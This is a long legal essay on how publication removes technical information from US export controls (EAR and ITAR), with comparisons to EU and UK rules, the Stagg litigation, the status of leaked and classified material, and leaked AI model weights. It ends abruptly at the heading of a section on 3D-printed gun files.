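# Publication as an exit from export control, and how to govern the decision to publish

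## How publication takes information out of export control

Export controls are government rules about what people and companies may send to other countries or share with foreigners. They cover knowledge as well as goods such as missiles and computer chips. Cremean (2026), writing about American AI policy, describes them as federal regulations that restrict the cross-border movement of goods, services, technology, information and money.

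The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data.

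Both sets of rules exclude most unclassified information that is already public. Under the EAR, a company that needs government permission to email a design to an engineer in Shanghai can usually post the same design on an open website without asking anyone. After that, nobody needs permission to send it anywhere. The decision to publish is therefore often the last point at which a government could step in.

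### What a licence is

An export licence permits a certain type of export transaction, and there is no general licence to be an exporter. According to an archived US government guide, *Do I need an export license to ship my product*, only a small share of American exports need a licence, and whether one is needed depends on the product, its destination and how the recipient intends to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists nuclear proliferation, missile technology, and chemical and biological weapons among the concerns behind the requirement.

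BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items. Items under its authority that are not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of these can be exported without a licence. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, warns that an EAR99 item can still require a licence because of its destination, customer or use.

Publication takes information outside BIS's jurisdiction, so it is no longer "subject to the EAR". This goes much further than removing a licence requirement. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, though most of it needs no licence. When an item is not subject to the EAR, its destination and the customer no longer matter for EAR purposes.

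### Exports that never cross a border

The definition of "export" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers shipping a crate or emailing a file abroad. It also covers the "release" of technology, which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer releases technology by explaining it to a foreign person, in speech or in writing. Letting a foreign visitor inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works is also a release.

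When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains to the university's researchers that no equipment or material has to leave the country. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected immigration statuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutes, biochemical firms, and the medical and computer sectors as typical licence holders.

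The ITAR produce much the same result in a different way. Under the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, a US person generally needs a licence to disclose military technical data to a foreign person in person, by telephone or electronically.

A control on exports to foreign persons can end up binding everyone, as happened when the US government treated access to hosted AI models as an export. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that foreign nationals working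 legally in the United States were a particular difficulty. On July 1, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government was lifting the order.

### The rule on published information

Under section 734.7(a) of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, when it has become available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, gives a non-exhaustive list of examples: subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, public websites, and manuscripts that an author submits to a journal for publication. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so an ordinary journal article qualifies even though its publisher forbids copying.

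When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last rewrote its definition of "published", commenters asked whether an exporter could remove a controlled technology from export control just by publishing it. One observed that the wording seemed to allow this. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up. A third warned of intentional abuse. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) records these objections, but BIS kept the rule and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR.

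The ITAR counterpart is section 120.34, which uses the term "public domain" in a sense unrelated to expired copyright. Information is in the public domain if it is published and generally accessible to the public through one of the listed routes. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list, which includes newsstands, bookstores and second-class mail but not the internet. The entry that would most naturally fit a web posting covers public release "in any form", but only after the relevant government department has approved it. The Export Law Blog, a practitioner's site, reports that DDTC has previously taken the view that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain. So a defence contractor cannot count on a website posting to remove information from control under the ITAR, as it would under the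 EAR.

The EAR test attaches to the information. It does not attach to the person who holds it. A licence goes to a particular exporter for particular transactions, and a competitor with the same know-how must apply for its own. Publication works differently. Once one holder has published a technology, it is free for all of them, including a rival firm that has spent ten years keeping the identical technique locked in a safe. The rival need not have agreed to the release or even know about it. (Whether a thief's posting has the same effect is a harder matter. BIS accepted in 2016 that its definition does not address posting by someone other than the rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.)

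Publishing an article frees only the information in it from export control, and any techniques left out stay controlled. The rule covers only unclassified information, and BIS has excluded from it certain encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

### What can and cannot be undone

People often say that publication is irreversible, and they can mean two different things by it.

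One reason publication cannot be undone is that copies spread and nobody can collect them again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, "cannot be recalled" once released, and the same is true of a published PDF.

Publication also ends BIS's legal jurisdiction over the information, so the agency can no longer refuse a licence for it or attach conditions to one.

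Legal irreversibility is the weaker of the two. Part 734 of the EAR, which contains the published rule, by its own terms sets out only how far the government has exercised its legal authority over exports, not the limits of that authority. BIS can therefore narrow the rule for a class of information, as the gun-file exception shows. An amendment restores a legal duty but does not recover copies already in circulation. Its practical value depends on how far the information has already spread and whether the people of concern obey American regulations.

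Export control can end while information is still secret in practice. A file posted on an obscure public site for an afternoon may be legally published at once, even if it has reached no one. The commenter who called this a loophole had a fair complaint. But BIS's answer gives exporters certainty, because they don't have to prove how many people downloaded something before relying on the rule.

### Why the exemption exists

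Free speech is the constitutional reason for leaving published information out of export control. Requiring a licence to publish an article is a prior restraint, meaning that someone needs government permission before speaking, and American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme for model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, should carry First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech at all. If so, the case for protecting a scientific paper in plain English is stronger still.

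Science also depends on researchers reading and criticising each other's results. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, defined "fundamental research", broadly as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. BIS adopted that idea in the EAR, which exclude technology arising from such research from the start, provided the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes an earlier American law on atomic energy, which set up a special secrecy regime for nuclear data but still declared the free interchange of ideas "essential to scientific and industrial progress".

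The most practical reason is that controlling published information would be futile. A licence requirement is meant to keep something from particular recipients, and if they can download it anyway, the requirement burdens only people who obey the law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that export controls on hardware work reasonably well when the controlled object is material and traceable. A file on thousands of hard drives is hard to trace. Other countries might not help either. BIS noted in 2016 that its definition of "published" is substantially the same as the one used by the four multilateral export control regimes the United States belongs to, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. If the United States required licences for public information, it would hold Americans to a rule that this common definition does not call for.

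Futility is a reason to stop licensing information once it is public, but not a reason to leave authors free to publish it. If anything, it favors control before publication, because control afterward will not work. The case for leaving authors free to publish has to rest on the arguments from speech and science. Anyone who wants to change the rule for some dangerous class of information has to answer those two arguments, and pointing to the existence of the internet is not enough to do so.

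### One method, from secret to article

Suppose a biotechnology company in the United States works out a better way to produce a toxin, and both the toxin and the technology for making it are on the Commerce Control List. The company treats the method as a trade secret.

At this stage the method is subject to the EAR. To send it to a partner laboratory abroad, the company must check the destination and the recipient, and in this example it needs a licence. Showing the protocol to a staff chemist who is a foreign national on a work visa is a deemed export to her home country and may need a separate licence, but a colleague with a green card can read it without one.

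Writing a method up in scholarly form does not by itself remove it from export control. The EAR used to include a question and answer about a doctoral thesis on controlled technology that had never gone into general distribution. According to the answer, in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, sending a copy overseas was subject to the EAR unless the thesis was readily available in the university library (for instance, on open shelves with a catalogue entry) or qualified as fundamental research. Under the present definition, too, a manuscript kept private is not published.

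Now the company changes its mind, perhaps because a patent looks unpromising and a paper would impress investors. Its scientists write up the method and submit it to a journal with a foreign editor. The submission counts as publication under section 734.7(a) because they intend the paper to become public if the journal accepts it. The file can therefore go abroad without a licence, possibly months before the public can read it.

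Once the article is published, the EAR allow the company to send it to anyone and the chemist on the work visa to read it at her desk. They also allow a competitor that had discovered the same method and kept it secret to share that information. BIS has no export jurisdiction over the article, even if it learns the next morning that a foreign weapons programme has a copy.

The toxin and any listed production equipment are still controlled, as are the unpublished refinements that made the process reliable in the company's own plant, which may matter a good deal to someone trying to repeat it. The EAR also covers certain activities related to chemical or biological weapons by US persons anywhere in the world, so a scientist who reads the article cannot assume that helping a weapons programme apply it is lawful. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* reminds researchers that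 sanctions and contractual duties can continue to apply when information is public.

The company needed permission to share the method with one foreign chemist but not to publish it. At no point did the EAR require anyone to ask whether the method should be public.

### Where control can still act

A government worried about such a method therefore has to act before release or control something other than the information. Khawam likewise concludes that once an AI model's weights are public, export controls can work only at other chokepoints.

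There are three policy options. Prepublication licensing would legally require people to get government permission before making certain information public. Under voluntary review, authors would submit their work to a government, a journal or an expert body before release, with no legal duty to submit it or to follow the reviewer's decision. Accepting the gap would leave publication unlicensed and rely on controls over people, materials, equipment and uses.

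## Working out whether a planned release is free of control

Anyone who wants to rely on the publication rules must answer five questions before a release. Is the information classified or nuclear Restricted Data? Do the ITAR or the EAR govern it? Does a carve-out keep that kind of information under control even after publication? Will anyone who wants the material be able to get it? Will recipients be free to pass it on? Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an unfavorable answer early on usually makes the later ones pointless.

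### The five checks

The EAR's publication rule covers only unclassified material. In its 2016 rewrite, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "unclassified" means not classified under Executive Order 13526, the president's order on national security secrets. Restricted Data needs a separate check because the Atomic Energy Act, not that order, makes it secret. It covers nuclear weapon design, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and their use to produce energy. The government holds that it can include work a private person did without government money. If the information falls into either category, the author needs the government to declassify it, and the export rules do not remove that requirement.

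The next step is to determine whether the ITAR or the EAR applies. *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a State Department proposal to revise the ITAR's definitions, explains that the EAR covers, with few exceptions, whatever is not on the department's Munitions List of military items. An author who cannot tell which applies can ask DDTC, the office that runs the ITAR, for a ruling by filing a commodity jurisdiction request.

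The EAR's carve-outs are for certain encryption software and machine-ready gun files. BIS confirmed in 2016 that a printed book of encryption source code is not itself subject to the EAR, while the same code in electronic form can be. Object code, the form a computer runs, falls outside the EAR only if it is publicly available and its source code meets further conditions.

Access can be open even if it is charged for or controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that a library is open to the public even if it controls entry to prevent theft or protect its users. A conference can charge a fee reasonably related to its costs and still be open. According to the University of Tennessee at Martin, it can also limit attendance if it admits people in order of application or by technical competence.

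A confidentiality agreement counts as a restriction on passing the material on, but copyright and ordinary property rights in the physical copy do not.

### Whether publishing itself needs a licence

People most often miss the question of whether an exemption for public information covers the act of making it public, since the material is not yet public on the day of release.

Section 734.7(a)(5) of the EAR (eCFR) treats certain submissions as already published. It covers manuscripts, presentations, computer-readable datasets, formulas, algorithms and other representations of knowledge, provided the sender intends them to become public if accepted. The recipients must be co-authors, editors or reviewers, whether American or foreign; researchers doing fundamental research; or organisers of open conferences or similar gatherings. A sender who meets both conditions needs no EAR licence.

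Posting directly to a public website has the same result. BIS treats the upload itself as free of control, although the regulation's phrase "has been made available" could be read to require earlier publication. An official answer printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.11 Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls* (2010) excluded from the EAR any technology "made public by the transaction in question". BIS later removed that set of answers from the regulations, but a Department of Commerce brochure repeats the result for a paper sent to a foreign journal.

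The clause is less clear about people other than the sender. It seems more sensible to read it as protecting only the submission than to read it literally. On the literal reading, a submission makes the technology "published", which would free a rival to email the same method abroad while the manuscript is still with the editor. A cautious rival would wait for the paper to appear.

The ITAR have no submission clause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34* lists eight routes into the public domain, and some are narrower than their EAR counterparts. A conference counts only if it takes place in the United States. Fundamental research counts only at accredited American institutions of higher learning, which excludes company laboratories. A web posting needs approval from the "cognizant" government department or agency, meaning the one with legal authority over the information.

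It is debatable whether an author also needs approval for the other routes, such as selling a book. The regulation simply treats information as public if it is published and on sale at bookstores. In 2015 the Department of State proposed to write an approval requirement into the definition. It said the requirement was "not new", because publishing controlled technical data releases it and a release needs authorisation. BIS, which was revising its own definition, received thirty comments opposing a provision in State's definition that had no EAR counterpart, almost certainly the approval requirement. State's proposal would also have treated a manuscript under review as public, as the EAR do. The current text contains neither change. A defence contractor who publishes without approval is therefore relying on a reading that the enforcing department has rejected.

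Under the ITAR's licensing rules in the eCFR, technical data that the right agency has cleared for public release needs no export licence, even before it is published. Most of the other exemptions in the same list do not cover exports to proscribed destinations, but this one does.

### The European and British readings

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines information "in the public domain" in nearly the same words as the EAR, as technology or software that "has been made available" without restrictions on passing it on. Member governments agree on this list and apply it through their own laws. But the list has no clause on submissions and does not specify whether the first release needs a licence.

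The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which is non-binding guidance for researchers, takes the past tense literally. In the Commission's view the exemption covers only technology that is already public. An intention to publish is not enough, and releasing controlled technology without authorisation could itself violate export controls. The underlying EU regulation supports this, since its definition of "export" includes making technology available electronically to people outside the EU. The Dutch government took the same line in 2012, when it required a licence for an influenza paper. (Australia goes further for some military technology and makes unapproved publication an offence in its own right.)

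Few papers should need such a licence. The EU controls only the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a listed level of performance. The Commission gives the example of a converter chip that is listed if it has a resolution of at least 16 bits and takes more than 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach the speed but not the resolution is not controlled. The Commission expects publications will rarely meet the threshold in their entirety, and Aalto University in Finland tells its researchers that publishing may need a licence but typically does not.

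Basic scientific research has its own exemption. The Commission suggests judging whether research qualifies partly by its Technology Readiness Level, a nine-step scale of maturity. Work at levels 1 and 2 generally qualifies, work at levels 3 and 4 may qualify depending on the case, and anything higher does not.

According to the British government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, research is not in the public domain until it is published and accessible, so sending controlled research abroad for peer review needs a licence. The licence requirement ends on publication. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, dates this clarification to August 2, 2024. The government is less direct about whether open publication is controlled, but it says it does not aim to vet scientific papers. HEECA (2022), an association for export control in British universities, tells members that publishing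 in a journal or on a preprint server open to anyone "is not controlled".

If HEECA is right, a British scientist may need a licence to email a draft to one reviewer in Boston but not to post the same draft publicly. HEECA warns researchers not to use publication to share controlled technology. Imperial College London adds that the academic exemptions cover only dual-use software and technology, not military items, and are overridden by controls on weapons-related end uses.

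The exemption requires information to be public already under the Commission's reading, but not under the EAR. First publication can itself need permission in the EU, and under the ITAR as the State Department interprets them. In Britain, the clear requirement for permission applies to sending the draft abroad.

### A paper sent to a foreign journal

An American author who intends to publish a paper can send it to a foreign journal without an EAR licence, even if it contains dual-use technology that would normally need one. A funder's right to clear the paper first does not change the paper's status under the EAR, although the author still has to respect that right.

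If the journal rejects the paper and the author submits it to another, the submission clause applies again. If she gives up on publishing and the company decides to keep the method to itself, the protection ends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), research results within the EAR's scope become subject to the EAR once their holder decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. Any copy she sends abroad after that decision is an ordinary export. The status of the copies that foreign reviewers already hold is arguable.

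Had the paper contained ITAR technical data, she would have needed approval before sending it, unless the work qualified as university fundamental research.

The European Commission gives the example of an EU researcher who wants to publish an article on the development of signal analysers in an American journal. An EU general authorisation covers exports of this technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because he knows that the article will be available worldwide. The Commission advises him to contact his national authority. He may be able to cut or rewrite the controlled passages, or restrict access to them, and if not he can apply for an individual licence. If the publisher is outside the EU, the last person inside the EU who decides to send the material is responsible for applying.

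A British author needs a licence to send the same controlled content abroad for review. It is still debatable whether she could avoid needing one by posting a preprint first.

### A dataset behind an identity check

If a laboratory puts controlled technical data on a server and asks each visitor to prove their identity, whether the release is free of control depends on how the laboratory uses that information.

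If staff consider each application and refuse some, the data are not available to the public and stay subject to the EAR. The Commission likewise states expressly that information is not in the public domain if its owner decides individually who gets access. Each foreign download is then an export that may need a licence. A laboratory that screens applicants for safety reasons therefore also has to check licence requirements.

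A system may instead record each user's name and let everyone in. The Commission does not regard registration or a fee as a restriction so long as everybody may register or pay. The University of Cambridge, however, tells its researchers that under British controls, information requiring registration is not in the public domain. The EAR text does not mention identity checks. BIS's tolerance of guarded library doors suggests that a check which excludes nobody would pass, but that is an inference. The case for allowing such a check is weaker still under the ITAR, since the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* recognises only websites "with no access controls".

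Restricting access to data only during peer review is easier under the EAR, because the submission clause covers datasets. The laboratory can give foreign reviewers access if it intends to publish the data on acceptance.

### Model weights under a restrictive licence

Suppose a company posts an AI model's weights for anyone to download, under a licence with conditions. Assume that the weights are controlled and that they count as technology or software, though neither is obvious.

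If the licence lets everyone copy and share the weights, posting them publishes them under the EAR. A ban on certain uses, such as military work, probably makes no difference, because the test concerns further dissemination and recipients can still pass the weights on.

A ban on redistribution is harder to classify. Read literally, it is a restriction on further dissemination, so the weights would stay subject to the EAR even though anyone can download them. The company could reply that its ban is no different from a journal's copyright notice, but this assumes that copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled, and that the ban does not also rest on contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed copyright and property rights in the physical medium among the restrictions that do not matter, but did not mention contract terms.

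Many licences fall in between and allow sharing only on the same conditions. The GNU Project, which promotes free software, reads the Wassenaar definition as covering such software but admits that no lawyer has checked this interpretation. The reading is also plausible for the EAR, because anyone may still pass the material to anyone else. A company that wants more certainty could drop the ban on redistribution.

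The position in the EU is nearly the reverse. The Commission takes "without restrictions" to be mainly about who can get access, so a ban on redistribution may matter little. The problem is the first release, because the Commission applies its rule on unpublished material to open-source software as well as to papers.

### Common errors

The EAR clause protects submissions made to particular kinds of recipient with a real intention to publish. Authors sometimes send drafts abroad with only a vague idea that the work may be published some day, which is not enough. The clause also does not cover an engineer who sends a write-up to a foreign customer for comment. In Britain, HEECA warns that sending controlled technology to a funder or collaborator before publication needs a licence, even when a paper is forthcoming.

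A synthesis is not necessarily public just because all its sources are. The Commission's example is maraging steel, a very strong alloy that the EU controls above certain specifications. A historical overview of production methods that are already public is not controlled, but a new process that meets the specifications is controlled until it becomes public, unless it counts as basic research. A review article that only quotes published steps contains nothing new to control, but working out which steps to combine, and at what settings, may produce know-how that nobody has published.

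Researchers also rely on one agency's clearance for another agency's data. The Department of Energy's *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain* warns that the department may pay for research without having the authority to release it. The department would probably be the right agency to approve the release of information about the nuclear fuel cycle, but DDTC has authority over technical data for items on the Munitions List. A scientist may regard work on high explosives as fundamental research, but DDTC holds that no research on high explosives qualifies. If someone knows about the ITAR requirement and publishes anyway, the Department of Energy treats the violation as wilful and requires a report to both the State and Justice Departments.

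## Whether leaked information counts as published

The checks described so far assume that the person releasing the information is entitled to release it, but an employee, a hacker or a careless business partner can also put a controlled file on an open website. Whether that ends export control depends on which regulations cover the file. A court has answered part of the question under the ITAR, but the answer under the EAR is still uncertain.

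### The EAR do not specify who must publish

The EAR's phrase "has been made available to the public" does not specify who must release the information, so read literally it covers stolen information that is later posted publicly. The rest of the section supports that reading. In the eCFR text, the sender's intention matters for manuscripts under review but not for internet postings, and there are exceptions for encryption software and gun files but none for stolen material. BIS also had a model for such an exception, because the Department of State proposed an express one for unauthorised releases under the ITAR on the same day in June 2015 that BIS proposed its wording. The agencies posted a side-by-side comparison of their drafts on their websites.

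The opposite reading, that leaked information is not published, relies on the words "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A thief cannot waive the owner's rights, and trade secret law can still forbid people who know about the theft from passing the file on. One can therefore argue that the public has gained access to the technology but not the freedom to spread it. BIS did not mention trade secrets among the restrictions it disregards.

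The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to settling this question in 2016, when it left postings by people other than the rightful owner to "other laws and regulations". This suggests BIS thought that stolen technology was no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once posted, since it could easily have said otherwise. But BIS may also have noticed a gap in the rules and left it alone.

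The literal reading seems better, partly because the EAR generally let an owner publish without asking BIS, so a thief who leaks the information isn't bypassing a government veto. The thief does take the decision to publish away from the owner, but trade secret and computer crime laws exist to protect owners. Still, this is an inference from the wording, and an exporter who wants to rely on somebody else's theft would be wise to ask BIS first.

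### What the State Department proposed in 2015

The ITAR raise a different problem because the State Department believes it can veto publication. In 2015 it proposed requiring anyone who wanted to make technical data public to first get approval from DDTC, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, a government contracting office with authority over the data, or another official with such authority. The requirement would have applied even to data that a private company had developed with its own money.

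Under a Department of State proposal, data released without approval would have remained technical data, however many people had seen it. The proposal would also have made it a violation to pass such data on "if, and only if," the person doing so knew that the original release was unauthorised. The department noted that it could itself tell someone that a release had been unauthorised and that further sharing would be a violation, which would give them that knowledge.

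A separate clause would have defined exports to include making technical data available on a public network. The department considered this a clarification of an existing control. Anyone who posted technical data without approval would violate the ITAR, even if they didn't know a foreigner would read it.

The State Department received about 12,787 comments on the proposed changes, according to the trial court's 2016 opinion in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. The Export Law Blog disputed the department's claim that the approval requirement was "not new", because the government had described "public domain" very differently in the Bernstein case, a 1990s lawsuit over encryption. Another objection was that requiring a licence to repeat public information is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

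The Department of State left the new definition and the internet clause out of its 2016 rule. It promised to deal with them in separate rulemakings and said existing controls would stay in place until then. The department's old interpretation therefore remained, although the regulatory text did not contain it.

DDTC has still not added the approval requirement. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions without adding it. *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) covers the ten rules that DDTC planned for the following year, none of which would revise the public domain definition.

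### What the Stagg case decided

Christopher Stagg, the lawyer who compiled that list, had earlier sued the State Department. His firm, Stagg, P.C., which advises on export controls, wanted to use examples of technical data from bookstores and libraries in its talks and on its website. The government had never approved the release of that material, and after the 2015 proposal the firm feared prosecution for repeating it.

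The early rulings went against the firm. In January 2016 a trial judge refused to block enforcement while the case went on. The firm would not describe the data it planned to use, so the judge assumed the worst, namely sensitive defence data from an unauthorised source. An appeals court upheld the refusal that December. At the hearing, the government's lawyer confirmed that the department read the existing rules as requiring a licence.

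Stagg, P.C. (2017) then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The firm complained that the government could refuse a licence for any reason and faced no meaningful deadline, and that no court could review a refusal. The Court declined to hear the case.

The case returned to the trial court and then to the federal appeals court in New York, where Judge Leval (2020) rejected the department's interpretation in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*. He found that the ITAR do not require prior approval for material available from bookstores and libraries. Because the text was unambiguous, the department's 2015 statement to the contrary "has no effect". The firm could therefore repeat the material without a licence.

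The court held that the firm's constitutional claims were moot because the firm had never needed a licence. It set aside the trial court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed, without deciding whether the ITAR's licensing system is constitutional for people who do need a licence. But Leval noted that the finding about the firm's plans has "preclusive effect", which should stop the government from arguing the same point against the firm again.

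The ruling does not turn on how the material reached the shelf. If a magazine printed a stolen but unclassified missile drawing and newsstands sold it, the drawing would be in the public domain on this reasoning. The court also held that merely collecting public domain items together does not bring them back under control, although changing their technical content does. (The government still maintains that an expert who combines public data in order to apply them to a weapon can create new technical data. The court did not need to decide that, because the firm only wanted to teach.)

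The case gives much less guidance on websites, where most leaks end up. The firm's complaint mentioned only bookstores and libraries, so the appeals court refused to consider material taken from the internet. The trial judge had considered it in 2019, and held that an online library can count as a library but the internet as a whole cannot, and that uploading technical data to a public site is an export. Her reasoning is careful and may persuade other judges, but the appeals court set aside the judgment it supported.

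The guidance DDTC posted during the lawsuit is even narrower. In it, DDTC confirms that nobody needs approval to republish material from printed books, newspapers, journals and magazines obtained from a physical bookstore, newsstand or public library, or by post.

### Classified information after a leak

Classified information stays classified after a leak because only an authorised official can declassify it. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. If it did, anyone with access to a secret could end its protection. Officials also have reason not to treat a leaked document as open, because doing so would confirm that it is genuine.

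The EAR's publication rule covers only unclassified technology, so a leak cannot make a classified design count as published, however widely it circulates. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks released US diplomatic cables, the White House budget office reminded federal employees and contractors that classified documents on public websites were still classified.

As reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the ITAR defines "technical data" to include classified information relating to military items, but excludes public domain information from the whole definition. On a literal reading, a classified drawing would stop being technical data once bookstores sold it. That would give little protection to anyone holding a copy, because the Espionage Act applies separately from export control. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national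 defence information, although he never held an American security clearance.

### The leaker, the re-poster and the reader

For unclassified information, the legal risk depends a good deal on what each person did and knew.

A leaker who emails a controlled file to a foreign contact without a required licence has made an ordinary unlicensed export. Posting the file publicly the next day does not cure the violation. A foreign hacker who copies the file for himself also needs whatever authorisation the owner would have needed to send it to him. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this rule to the EAR in 2016 without a knowledge requirement, so the hacker can be liable even if he didn't know the file was controlled.

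The result is stranger when an American employee uploads the file straight to an open website. If a leak counts as publication, the upload is not controlled and the employee may not have broken any EAR rule, although he could still be prosecuted under trade secrets law and sued by his employer. If a leak does not count, the upload is an export to every country where someone can download the file.

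Under the ITAR the leaker faces greater legal risk, because the State Department regards the unapproved posting itself as an export. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty was about $1.18 million when the Stagg case ended.

A person who reposts a file he knows was leaked does not violate the EAR if the leak released the information from EAR control. If it did not, his posting may be a fresh unlicensed export. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten also forbids people to store, use or forward an item when they know that someone exported it in violation of the rules. Under the ITAR, the answer depends on where he found the material. After Stagg, he may repeat what he found in a bookstore or library, which the 2015 proposal would have made a violation. If his only source is an ordinary website, he probably needs a licence, and his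 knowledge of the leak makes it easier for a prosecutor to show that he acted wilfully.

Someone who merely comes across the file on an open site is in the safest position. An American who reads it at home exports nothing under either set of rules. But if she sends it to a colleague abroad while the EAR still control it, she may have made an unlicensed export, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that she knew. The rule written for hackers covers causing a release to oneself "through use of 'access information' or otherwise", so on a strict reading a foreign reader might violate it just by clicking on the link. That would be a very harsh result, and it is another reason to prefer the view that a leak frees the information.

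The 2015 ITAR proposal would have treated this innocent sharer better than the present rules do. It included a clause under which passing on publicly available data was not a violation unless the sharer knew that its release was unauthorised. The State Department shelved the whole proposal, and the current ITAR contain no such clause. Leval observed that the civil penalty provision does not mention the exporter's state of mind, but he expressed no view on whether it matters.

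### Stolen model weights

AI model weights are a good test of whether leaked information counts as published, because a thief who copies one set of files can take most of what a company spent millions of dollars to produce.

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, under a non-commercial licence to researchers whom it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with each other, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the weights continued to circulate. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download.

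Export law played little part in the LLaMA leak because no entry on the Commerce Control List named model weights in 2023. (A January 2025 rule was meant to control some unpublished weights, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce it.) The leak is therefore good evidence of how fast leaked weights can spread, but no evidence of how BIS would treat a leak.

In a similar leak in January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older Mistral model. He did not demand its removal but suggested that the poster credit the company. Even if only a rightful owner can publish something, an owner who knowingly leaves a leaked file online may come close to publishing it.

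Suppose an American company keeps a model's weights secret, and exporting them needs an EAR licence. An employee then posts them through BitTorrent.

If the leak counts as publication, anyone, including the company, may send the leaked weights anywhere without an EAR licence. Newer versions that were not leaked stay controlled, as do unpublished training methods. A company tired of waiting for a licence might arrange a leak, but it could also publish the weights itself, so a fake theft would mainly help it avoid blame. The Bureau of Industry and Security has partly anticipated staged leaks, since it would hold a company liable for conspiring with a thief, or for storing technology where the company knew someone would take it unlawfully.

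If the leak does not count as publication, the company still needs a licence to send a foreign customer files that the customer can download for free. American websites that host copies may be exporting them too. The weights may be controlled only because BIS sent the company an is-informed letter, which is a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. In that case, the control applies only to the company the weights were stolen from, and not to a stranger who finds the files online.

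On either view, BIS does not blame an unwitting victim when a hacker releases its information. That is fair to the victim, but it means the publication rules do little to make companies guard their weights well.

### Choosing between two bad rules

If leaked information counts as published, one angry employee can end controls that have protected it for years, though the loss may be smaller than it sounds. A foreign intelligence service that steals a weapon design has good reason to keep it secret, so the rule on publication rarely affects what it does. The people who post stolen files are more often insiders, activists and extortionists, and once the files are public, a determined adversary can get a copy regardless of American law.

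Continued control can slow the spread of information in the first days after a leak. During the Stagg case, the government's lawyer gave the example of somebody putting information from an obscure journal on the internet. The information was technically public before, but far more people can now find it. A rule against knowing republication could keep a leaked file off large American websites while few people have it, though this benefit shrinks as copies spread.

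Permanent control burdens people who did nothing wrong. A drawing on an open website usually doesn't show whether an official approved its release. A teacher who wants to use it would have to trace its origin, ask the government or leave it out, and many would leave it out even when using it would be lawful.

Liability based on knowledge, as in the 2015 proposal, is the most sensible compromise on offer. It would keep the leaker fully liable and protect readers who don't know the information was leaked. But it works badly for journalists, who often know that a document was leaked and may have good reasons to publish it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in the recording. The same protection probably would not extend to a working missile design.

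The proposal also didn't say when control would end, so someone who knew of the original leak would have needed permission to share the data even after every library had a copy. A better rule would let control lapse once the information was widely available, though officials would then have to decide what counts as widely available.

The government would also need to use notices carefully. If it writes to a website to say that a file is controlled and was released without authorisation, the website and anyone else who sees the letter can infer that the file is probably genuine.

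## The rule that keeps 3D-printed gun files under control after publication

The EAR's rule for machine-ready gun files keeps a file under control no matter how many people have downloaded it. The rule grew out of a long dispute between the US government and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files. The courts have decided most of that dispute without ruling on whether the files are speech.

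### The 2013 posting and the first lawsuit

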